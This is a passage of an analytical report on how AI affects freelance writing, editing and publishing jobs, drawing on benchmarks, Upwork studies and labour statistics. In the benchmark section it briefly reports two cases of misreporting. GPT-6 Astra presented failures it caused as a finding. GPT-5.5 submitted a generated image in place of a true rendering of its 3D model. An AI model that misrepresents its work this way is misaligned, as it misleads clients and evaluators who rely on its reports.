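Hardly any of the index is writing. It uses the categories of the freelance platform Upwork but includes no projects from the four for writing and editing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing, business writing and copywriting because AI could already do many of those projects in 2025, so including them would have revealed little. Most of the index is visual or technical work such as video, graphic design and computer-aided design, with some translation and market research. Report writing was among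 the few things that agents did well even in the first round. The figure of 41.3 per cent is therefore probably too low for routine writing.

The index's figure is probably too high for other parts of a writer's job. The projects came with complete briefs, and the agents were told not to ask questions. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. A copywriter may spend the first day finding out what the brief left out, and the index does not test that work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of this and two similar benchmarks, concludes that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

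#### When an unreliable agent is worth trying

A client can save money with an AI agent that fails more often than it succeeds. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $10, and checking whether the result is usable takes $40 of the client's time. A client who tries AI first always spends $50, and also pays the freelancer $200 whenever the attempt fails.

- At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the average cost is $245, so trying AI first wastes money.
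- At 15.8 per cent it is about $218, still more than the freelancer alone.
- At 41.3 per cent it is about $167, and the client saves money although most attempts fail.

The break-even rate here is 25 per cent, the $50 divided by the freelancer's $200. Demand for freelancers could therefore change quite suddenly as models pass that rate, even if the models improve steadily. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work. A client who needs an expert to check the work might pay $150 for that, which would raise the break-even rate to 80 per cent.

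### Work judged by an employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On average, Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put the two leading models in an October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65 per cent.

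The percentages are the share of items on a marking list that the AI's work satisfied. They do not measure how much of an employee's time AI would save, since the remaining items may be the hardest. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An editor who corrected only the prose would have left the worst error in place.

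The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as one freelancer's, while Epoch requires everything it would expect of its own staff. This helps explain why Fable 5.2 succeeds on two-fifths of the freelance projects but on none of Epoch's tasks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Epoch also removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Both tests therefore tend to leave out the tasks AI does best.

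None of these tests measures copy-editing directly, but they include evidence on how well AI judges finished work. Hong reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent.

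In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true rendering of its crude 3D model. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Copy editors face a similar problem when a quotation reads well but does not match the transcript.

### Why wrong facts keep checking valuable

An AI model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models make something up. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

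*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. More capable models do not necessarily have lower rates. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, but its rate was 50 per cent, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's.

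The share of all answers that are wrong depends both on these rates and on how many facts a model can supply correctly. Suppose an article requires 100 facts and a model can supply 70 of them. At a rate of 59 per cent, it would get about 18 of the other 30 wrong and mark 12 as unknown. At 4 per cent, it would get about one wrong and mark 29 as unknown. A model that can supply 95 of the facts would get about three wrong at 59 per cent, so a model with a high rate can still be more accurate than one with a low rate that can supply far fewer facts.

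An admitted gap is much easier for an editor to deal with than a false statement. The gap is easy to see, but the 18 falsehoods are mixed in with 70 true statements that sound just as confident, so the editor has to check all 88 to find them. Switching to a model that seldom guesses could save a publisher many hours of checking, even if the prose gets no better. Giving the model access to sources should also help, since the test mainly measures recall, but someone then has to confirm that the source supports the sentence.

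### When a capable model still leaves work for people

Even if AI can write the article, the publisher may still need someone to take responsibility for it. Better models will not remove this responsibility, but they can greatly reduce the labour it requires. Suppose that a false claim costs a publisher $2,000 on average and that checking a page costs $40 and catches every error. Checking every page saves money as long as more than 2 per cent of pages contain such a claim. If a better model lowers the share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the publisher saves money by no longer checking every page. If each false claim instead led to a libel case costing $200,000, the threshold would fall to 0.02 per cent, and the publisher would keep paying for checks until models became far more accurate. Legal and medical editors are therefore safer in this respect than people who edit product descriptions.

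Private knowledge of their jobs gives writers and editors weaker protection from AI. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI at work, including a web content writer. They found that the tools miss much of the context of a user's job, which makes the output less useful and creates extra work. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common or serious the problem is. But software can already retrieve documents such as a house style guide and add them to a request, and better models should use them better.

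An editor also knows things that nobody has written down, such as that one author welcomes heavy cuts and another would withdraw the book over them. A model could use that knowledge too if someone supplied it, or if the publisher let the model read years of correspondence. Much of this barrier is therefore a lack of access and permission, which a more capable model would not fix by itself. A freelancer who works for a client only once also has little of this knowledge.

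Contact with sources depends partly on ability and partly on trust. An AI agent can email a press office to confirm a figure, and better models will probably take over many such queries. But a nurse who wants to report dangerous conditions at a hospital may talk only to a journalist she trusts to protect her name, and might refuse to talk to an AI system however well it interviews people. Someone also has to go to places where the facts are not yet online, such as a court hearing or a flooded street. Reporters do more of this work than copy editors, so it protects their jobs more.

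Some readers also want a human author, whatever the quality of the text. Hazra and colleagues describe experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses, in which evaluators rated identical texts higher when they were labelled as written by a person. Better AI writing would not remove this preference. It probably matters more for a memoir or a newspaper column than for a page about returns, where few readers think about the author.

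Readers can act on a preference for human authors only if they know where a text came from. The AI detector Pangram missed 97 per cent of the passages from the specially trained models, so readers would often have to rely on the publisher to tell them. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test how readers would choose between labelled texts, and note that people who prefer a human author may still buy the AI book if it is much cheaper.

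## What has happened to freelance writing and editing

Clients on freelance platforms can switch to AI almost as soon as they decide it writes well enough. On Upwork, one of the largest platforms, a client posts a job such as writing a blog article or proofreading a document, freelancers send proposals, and the contract usually ends when the freelancer delivers the work. A client who wants to try ChatGPT for the next article doesn't have to dismiss anyone and can just not post the job.

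Salaried work changes more slowly than freelance work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that an employed copywriter also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with customers, so an employer who automates the drafting still needs someone for the rest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that freelance platforms have high turnover and little regulation. A fall in work on a freelance platform is therefore a poor guide to how far salaried employment will fall.

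### The first year after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared those who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less, relative to the comparison group.

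The figure of 2 per cent probably understates the loss, because most freelancers start no new job in most months, and the statistical scale that Hui and colleagues used for such data does not convert neatly into percentages. The chance that a writer or editor started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level.

Experience and good ratings did not protect freelancers. Those with higher past earnings seem to have lost more, although many of the estimates by freelancer quality are imprecise. This is possibly because the best freelancers did not lower their prices when clients gained a cheap alternative.

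Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts instead of tracking freelancers. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21 per cent compared with posts for manual-intensive work. The fall for writing alone was about 30 per cent. The remaining automatable jobs were more complex and better paid, but freelancers faced more competition for them.

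Part of the difference between 2 and 21 per cent comes from who is in the data. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so their data leave out people who had given up and closed their accounts. A count of job posts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which freelancers kept their accounts.

Ole Teutloff and colleagues analysed over three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023, comparing skills that ChatGPT could replace or complement with skills it hardly affected. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025), demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to the market trend, and fell most for experienced workers. Demand for people who could build chatbots almost tripled. In skills that complement AI, such as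 coding, clients moved away from beginners. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that the sharpest falls were in short-term jobs.

Teutloff and colleagues also found that, in 2023, total demand for freelancers on the platform they studied was higher than when ChatGPT launched. More recent figures from Upwork are less encouraging.

### Content writing since 2023

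*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with the jobs clients post on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which supplied the data. Both companies benefit if the public believes that AI and freelancers complement each other, so the report's bad news for writers is more persuasive than its good news for other freelancers.

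Upwork postings for content writing, which includes blog posts, articles and scripts, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The category's share of all postings has continued to fall. It was 1.27 per cent in the first half of 2026, down 0.57 percentage points, or nearly a third, from a year before.

The table shows some of the largest changes over that year and each category's share of a sample of ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026.

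| Type of work | Change in share of Upwork postings (percentage points) | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 | 0.18% |
| Video and animation | +1.38 | 1.02% |
| Software testing | +0.58 | 0.08% |
| Content writing | −0.57 | 14.45% |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 | 0.15% |
| Web development | −1.98 | 0.46% |

Editing and proofreading, like sales copywriting, changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which could still be a steep fall for a small category.

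The change in content writing is consistent with clients using ChatGPT instead of hiring people. Web development is harder to explain this way because it lost the most share, although few of the conversations were about it. However, the sample came from consumer ChatGPT accounts, and programmers often use separate coding tools. Chin and colleagues studied 63 categories over a longer period, from early 2023 to late 2025. In 43 of them, the share of postings fell where ChatGPT use was heavy or rose where it was light. If ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated, we would expect about 31 or 32 categories to fit this pattern.

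#### Larger projects at nearly the same hourly rate

Chin and colleagues also examined postings that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Even among these postings, AI-generated written content lost share between 2023 and 2025. The categories that gained share were video production, social-media campaigns, marketing automation and connecting AI models to other software.

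AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings in the same category and month. On AI-related hourly jobs, freelancers worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but the advertised hourly rate was only about 1.5 per cent higher. Clients were therefore mainly paying for bigger projects. If people who can use AI were scarce, clients would probably have to offer a larger hourly premium.

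The projects also combine unusual sets of tasks. For every pair of tasks in each posting, Chin and colleagues checked how often clients had requested the two together before generative AI. Rare pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 per cent in others. For example, a client might ask one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics. This is some evidence that clients are rebuilding roles, but the comparison can't show that AI caused the change, because clients with ambitious projects may also be the most likely to ask for AI.

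A content writer can't easily move into such work. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others, which found that freelancers in exposed fields bid for work in other fields and for more valuable contracts, but skills tied to one field limited how far they could move. Some left the platform, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*.

### Strong profiles count for less

A fall in postings doesn't show which writers lose work. To find out, Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, examined the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had each started at least one contract in 2022. These freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

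Siddiq and Zhang first had to decide what makes a profile strong. They avoided choosing the important features themselves and let past hiring reveal them:

- A language model turned the text of each profile into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning.
- For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model that predicted a freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and work history, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate.
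- They ran the model with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged how much each kind of information raised or lowered the prediction for each freelancer. Statisticians call this average a Shapley value.
- They averaged the first three values, leaving out price, over the quarters before ChatGPT. The half of freelancers with the higher averages counted as having strong profiles.

Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than others. Siddiq and Zhang found that this advantage then shrank more in the kind of work most exposed to AI than in work that AI hardly affects. The extra narrowing was 6.2 per cent over the whole period after the release and 10.3 per cent in the last four quarters. If freelancers with strong profiles had previously won twice as many contracts as those with weak ones, a 10.3 per cent narrowing would leave them winning about 1.8 times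 as many.

These headline figures are for translation, which has the highest exposure score. Writers and editors score lower. Siddiq and Zhang assume that the effect is proportional to exposure, so we can scale their estimates down for writing and editing. All figures are relative to work with no exposure.

| Change after ChatGPT | Translators | Writers | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, whole period | −7.0% | −5.4% | −4.7% |
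| Contracts, last four quarters | −9.6% | −7.4% | −6.4% |
| Advantage of strong profiles, whole period | −6.2% | −4.8% | −4.1% |
| Advantage of strong profiles, last four quarters | −10.3% | −8.0% | −6.9% |
| Contracts of dearer freelancers relative to cheaper ones, last four quarters | −7.9% | −6.1% | −5.3% |

For freelancers with little work, contracts fell by more than the reported percentages. More than half of the quarters in the data contain no contract, so Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count before taking logarithms. For a translator who averaged one contract a quarter, a 7 per cent fall in the adjusted count means about 14 per cent fewer contracts.

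#### Whether cheaper freelancers gained

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the 7.9 per cent figure as an increase in contracts won by less expensive workers. The paper itself supports only the weaker claim that cheaper freelancers did better than more expensive ones. If the two groups are equally large, the translators' figures for the last four quarters imply that the more expensive half lost roughly 13 per cent of their work and the cheaper half roughly 6 per cent. Over the whole period after ChatGPT, the shift towards cheaper freelancers was too small to distinguish from zero.

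Siddiq and Zhang think clients see freelancers as more interchangeable now that AI has narrowed the differences in what they produce. That would fit Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which weak and strong writers using ChatGPT often handed in work of similar quality. Freelancers' education, past employment and reputation lost weight with clients, as did their self-descriptions. AI could have made self-descriptions worthless by letting anyone generate a polished profile, but the other three are harder to fake.

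The freelancers with the strongest profiles have lost some of their advantage, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model, losing the simple tasks should make experts more valuable. This suggests that many clients think AI supplies part of the expertise they used to pay for, which is discouraging for experienced writers who hope that AI will take over only the simple tasks.

The exact percentages are uncertain because exposure varies by job category, and the sample of nearly 50,000 freelancers covers only 102 categories. To check for chance results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. About 35 per cent of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the 6.2 per cent narrowing, and 17 per cent matched or exceeded the later figure of 10.3 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent matched both late results, the weaker advantage of strong profiles and the shift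 towards cheaper freelancers.

Siddiq and Zhang also took the profiles and hourly rates from a single snapshot in March 2026. Their data, like those of Hui and colleagues, leave out anyone who had closed an account by the time of collection. If writers closed their accounts more often than people in unexposed work, the true loss of contracts is larger than the estimate.

### When freelancers use the tool that competes with them

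Freelancers can use AI to work faster, but so can their competitors. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, programming, marketing and writing between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. Most of the sixteen thought it threatened someone else, such as beginners, people who did only basic tasks or workers in another field.

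One man had left graphic design for academic writing because AI could do the basic design tasks in two minutes. The freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but some now charged one dollar. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites and AI. A woman who worked in search engine optimisation and social media said that clients offered her less, telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients who say this can push down the price without using AI or knowing whether the result would be any good.

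Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". In a made-up example, a freelancer earns $20 for an article that takes four hours, or $5 an hour. With AI, the article takes two hours and the freelancer earns $10 an hour, until competitors do the same and the price of an article drops to $10. The freelancer is then back at $5 an hour and needs twice as many commissions to earn the same income. Giving up AI would cut the rate to $2.50 an hour, because each article would again take four hours.

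The interviews can't show how common this is. Only three people described pressure on prices directly, nobody said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and most participants were students. Hasan suggests testing the idea by tracking what clients offer for the same task over time and how many jobs go to new accounts.

### What the platforms tell investors

Upwork's management says the market is moving towards larger and more complex work. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported that contracts worth $100,000 or more had increased by 7 per cent in a year, and that the average value of a contract had risen by 9 per cent to a record. Clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, which was 55 per cent more than a year earlier and about an eighth of the $914 million they spent through the platform.

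Upwork earns money from this spending and needs investors to believe that clients will keep hiring people. The figures may be accurate, but a rising average doesn't mean that freelancers are better off. Suppose eight contracts pay $100 and two pay $1,000, so the average is $280. If clients give four of the small jobs to AI, the average rises to $400, although nobody earns more and four freelancers have lost a job.

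The number of clients on Upwork has been falling. It had 794,000 active clients in September 2025, 7 per cent fewer than a year earlier (Upwork, 2025), and 763,000 in June 2026, 4 per cent fewer than in June 2025 (Upwork, 2026). Averaging alone does not explain the increase in very large contracts, but that increase covers every kind of work on the platform, and few contracts for articles or proofreading are worth $100,000.

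Its rival Fiverr, which has traditionally sold many small jobs, is doing worse. Fiverr's revenue fell by 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and it lost 700,000 active buyers in a year, leaving 2.7 million, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026). The chief executive said that AI was automating simple tasks such as writing and translation. Projects worth more than $1,000 were still growing in programming, technology and design. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that Fiverr is now concentrating on complex projects.

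Both companies also have trouble attracting clients through search engines, because more people now ask AI assistants instead. PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) reports that Fiverr is restructuring in response. If fewer clients find a platform, its freelancers lose work even in fields where AI cannot replace them.

That alone would not explain why content writing has fallen so much faster than other work. But the change in search could hurt writers in a second way. Companies commission many blog articles mainly to attract visitors from search engines, and "blog writing" and "SEO writing" (search engine optimisation) are among the most common skills that Upwork's writers list. If people stop using search engines, some of those articles will no longer be worth commissioning, whether from a person or an AI. None of the platform studies separates this loss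 from work lost because AI writes the articles instead.

### Whether the work moved inside client firms

When a client doesn't hire a freelancer through a platform, the client may have written the text with AI, given it to an employee, hired a freelancer elsewhere or decided to do without the text. Platform records look the same in all four cases. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that moves to other platforms are uncommon and that online hiring is not a close substitute for offline hiring.

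*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines spending by firms that had paid freelance platforms in early 2022, using data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The platforms' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had used freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

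Some of these firms would have stopped using freelancers anyway. A company that hired a freelancer to write its website in 2022 may not have needed another since, and a sample of firms that were all using freelancers at the start is bound to include many such cases. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on the platforms with those that had hardly used them. The heavy users cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending more, by about three cents for each dollar cut. In the next group, the increase was about 30 cents. The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because a firm with unusually high freelance spending in one quarter will tend to spend less later. The data also cover all freelance work, including programming and design.

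The three cents covers only spending on AI, not the time employees spend using it. For example, a firm might stop paying a freelancer $200 for an article and spend $6 on AI instead. If a marketing employee who earns $40 an hour takes an hour and a half to write the prompts and check the result, the article costs $66. The firm saves $134, and $60 worth of the work moves from the freelancer to the employee.

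Several of Hasan's participants described a similar division of labour. Some clients generate an idea with AI and send it to a designer as the brief, while others build 60 to 70 per cent of a piece of software with AI, then look for a senior developer when they get stuck. In writing, the equivalent would be a client who generates the draft and hires an editor to repair it. If many clients did this, demand for editing should hold up better than demand for content writing. The small change in editing's share of Upwork postings is weak evidence of this.

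#### What the contracts imply about elasticity

We can't infer how elastic demand for text is from freelance contracts, because they leave out the text that clients now produce themselves. If AI halved the price of an article, a 30 per cent fall in freelance writing contracts would be consistent with either elastic or inelastic demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would want 2.83 times as many articles as before and would produce about three-quarters of them without a freelancer. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would want 1.41 times as many and would produce about half of them without one.

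Cheaper text has not brought freelance writers on Upwork enough new orders to replace those lost to AI. Content-writing postings there have fallen both in number and as a share of the market.

Stevens's figures seem to imply that demand for the work itself is inelastic, but only if employees' time is left out of total spending. Firms that replace a dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI are spending far less, and when a price falls and buyers spend less in total, the elasticity is below 1. But if firms use AI to produce many more articles than they used to buy, and staff spend an hour or more on each, total spending on text could be higher than before, even though none of the increase goes to freelancers.

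## How much of the job loss in publishing and media is due to AI

Salaried jobs in American publishing and media have fallen too, but some of these industries were shrinking long before ChatGPT. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Written publishing lost over 70,000, and film and sound recording lost nearly half of the total. Politano found similarly steep and long declines only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, and there is no general recession now.

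Two days later, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) blamed AI for the same losses. Politano leaves the question open. He thinks AI is probably one cause but also lists studio mergers, production moving abroad, the long decline of print, and audiences moving to social media. Media companies also say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.

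### Digital media and live entertainment

Politano's main evidence that AI is contributing to the job losses is that every digital subsector is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. This pattern would be expected if AI were a cause, since AI can generate songs and pictures but cannot replace a live concert.

This comparison is an informal version of difference-in-differences, so anything other than AI that hurts digital media but not concerts would produce the same pattern. For example, people who watch home-made videos instead of television dramas may go to just as many concerts as before. Live venues were also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so some of their growth since then was probably a return to normal.

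The contrast with live entertainment has also weakened. Payroll figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show that between October 2025 and October 2026, film and sound recording lost 19,600 jobs and broadcasting and content providers lost 15,200, but performing arts and spectator sports also lost 12,100. Specialised design, which includes graphic design, gained 4,000. Jobs in performing arts and spectator sports fell by only 2 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent in film and sound recording, and because the category includes sport, theatres and music venues may still have grown.

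### Which industries were already shrinking

American newspapers employed nearly 458,000 people in June 1990 and about 183,000 in March 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). Over the same period, jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting rose from about 30,000 to nearly 198,000.

The table shows average yearly changes before and after 2022, based on the annual series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2026).

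| Industry | 2017 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All written publishing | −6.6% | −5.2% |
| Newspapers | −8.9% | −8.1% |
| Magazines and other periodicals | −6.2% | −4.3% |
| Books | −2.7% | +2.5% |
| Traditional broadcasting | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| Film and sound recording | +0.5% | −5.2% |

Written publishing employed 269,700 people in 2022 and 229,500 in 2025. If it had kept shrinking at its earlier rate, it would have employed about 220,000 in 2025, so the earlier trend is enough to explain the whole loss. The industry also shrank faster before the pandemic than it has since 2022, by 5.6 per cent a year between 2012 and 2019, so the pandemic does not distort this comparison much.

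AI could account for more of the job loss if the 2022 rate of decline is used as the baseline. Written publishing shrank by only 1.5 per cent that year. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, the industry would have had about 28,000 more jobs in 2025 than it did. However, 2022 was probably an unusually good year because companies were recovering from the pandemic.

Job losses in publishing and media follow the decline of print more closely than the abilities of AI. Book publishers produce little except text, which AI can draft and edit, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of their employment rose by 7.6 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Newspapers, which depended on print advertising, lost more than a fifth of their jobs. But book publishers often hire freelancers to copy-edit, and replacing those freelancers with AI would not change the publishers' payrolls.

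These annual figures show a loss of about 40,000 jobs in written publishing, well below Politano's 70,000. They stop in 2025 and use older industry codes. Under those codes, as the data company ProximityOne explains, internet-only newspapers belong to a different industry, so any job cuts at online news sites are not included in these figures.

Newer monthly figures include the online publishers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of women in each industry and their share of its workforce. Dividing the first by the second suggests that written publishing fell from about 249,000 jobs in October 2025 to 232,000 in September 2026, a loss of 7 per cent in 11 months. That is slightly faster than the trend before 2022. It could be an early sign of AI's effect, but one year of preliminary figures is weak evidence.

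### What happened in film

Film and sound recording had no downward trend before 2022 apart from the pandemic, so its losses need a newer explanation. The monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) show when film and video production lost them:

- Employment reached 289,100 in October 2022, well above the 244,800 of February 2020, just before the pandemic.
- It had fallen to 233,400 by January 2023, then recovered to 251,800 by April.
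- Writers and actors went on strike that year, and by October employment was down to 204,100.
- It recovered again to 232,800 in February 2024, and two years later it was 185,200.

The drop of 55,700 by January 2023 came within about two months of ChatGPT's release, too soon for AI to have caused it. The studios had probably expanded too much in 2021 and 2022. The strikes explain much of the next drop. Across film and sound recording as a whole, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a loss of about 37,000 jobs between May and August 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of the loss of 47,600 production jobs since February 2024, though mergers, foreign production and social media are also plausible causes.

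In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, output fell by 1.4 per cent in 2024 and labour input by 6.5 per cent, so studios needed less American labour for each unit of output. If they had cut jobs only because audiences had left, output would have fallen about as fast as labour. AI could have caused the difference, but so could filming abroad, since an American studio can sell a film that a foreign crew made.

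Even the official totals are uncertain. In December 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put film and sound employment for that October at 390,000, but later revised the figure to 348,000. The 42,000 difference is nearly as large as Politano's estimate of a year's job losses across all creative industries.

### Who gained and lost where employers wanted AI skills

Three researchers at the US Copyright Office used Census Bureau data for 2018 to 2024 to study film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting and content providers (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026, *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*). Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, employment fell by 6.0 per cent on average in these industries and rose by 3.9 per cent in all others.

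Using a difference-in-differences method, Palmedo and colleagues estimate that each of the three industries had on average 1,432 fewer workers per state than if it had kept pace with the others. This estimate is hard to interpret because it is in workers rather than percentages. At 3.9 per cent growth, an industry with 30,000 workers adds 1,170 and one with 10,000 adds 390. Growth in large industries such as health care can therefore make a small industry's shortfall look bigger. To check the effect of the strikes, they also left out New York and California for two quarters of 2023, and the result hardly changed. That check would not remove any effect that lasted into 2024.

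They then counted the job advertisements that required AI skills in each metropolitan area, using data from the University of Maryland and the jobs-data company LinkUp. Their statistical model relates these counts to employment in different groups of workers, after allowing for local pay, population and total employment. The table shows the change in the number of jobs in the three industries associated with one additional AI advertisement in an area that already had two.

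| Group of workers | 2018 to 2022 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| High-school diploma | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Some college | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| Men | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Women | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Aged 22–24 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Aged 35–44 | +2.9 | +2.8 |
| Aged 45–54 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Aged 55–64 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

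Where employers wanted more AI skills, there were more jobs for graduates, men and people aged 25 to 54, and fewer for the youngest and oldest workers. The figures for women, and for people without a degree after 2022, are too small to distinguish from zero. Palmedo and colleagues conclude that the pattern became more polarised after generative AI arrived, but most of the changes in the table are small compared with their margins of error. The youngest workers were already doing badly in 2018 to 2022, so generative AI cannot be the only cause of their difficulties. The next section covers whether it has hurt young workers across the economy.

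In publishing alone, the figures improved after 2022 for all four education groups, rising from −0.9 to +0.7 for people with only a high-school diploma. But they are weak evidence about editors, because these statistics count software companies as publishers, and those companies employ about three-quarters of the industry's workers.

Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these patterns. Job advertisements show which workers employers want but not whom they hire, and an advertisement may only be for replacing someone who left. The advertisements also cover the whole information sector, including telecommunications, so a phone company's advertisement can be counted alongside job losses at a newspaper in the same city. The employment data leave out freelancers, who may have lost or gained work.

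### Jobs and pay of writers, editors and translators

Most people who work in publishing are neither editors nor reporters. In 2025 publishers employed 34,380 editors and 16,020 reporters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Publishing Industries (except Internet)*. Even if all of them worked in written publishing, they would make up only about a fifth of its employees. The rest include designers, managers and advertising salespeople. We therefore can't tell from a fall in publishing jobs how many editors lost theirs. Publishing job figures also leave out writers who work for banks, hospitals or software companies.

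Official pay figures show no collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these medians for May 2025:

| Occupation | Median annual pay |
|---|---|
| Technical writers | $90,390 |
| Editors | $77,920 |
| Writers and authors | $76,910 |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | $62,200 |
| Interpreters and translators | $60,170 |
| All US occupations | $50,980 |

It expects little or no change in total employment in media and communication occupations between 2025 and 2035.

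The pay-data site WageDex reports that median pay for writers and authors rose by 6.4 per cent in the year to May 2025. But the median was $73,690 in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, so it rose by only 4.4 per cent over two years, probably less than inflation. Median pay can also rise because the worst-paid people lose their jobs, as Upwork's average contract value can when small jobs disappear.

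The pay survey also covers only employees, and counts 47,940 writers and authors among them. Data USA's *Writers & authors* puts the whole workforce at 183,220 in 2024, up from 145,174 in 2014. The difference suggests that most writers work for themselves, so official pay figures leave out the people most like the Upwork freelancers who have lost contracts.

Income surveys of authors and translators can fill this gap, but their results depend heavily on who replies. Suppose a translators' association surveys its 1,000 members, of whom 200 have lost work to AI. If 15 per cent of those 200 reply, but only 5 per cent of the others, the association receives 30 replies from people who lost work and 40 from people who didn't. It would report that 43 per cent had lost work, more than twice the true share. A survey with a low response rate can therefore show that some translators have lost income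 to AI, but not reliably how many.

### What share belongs to AI

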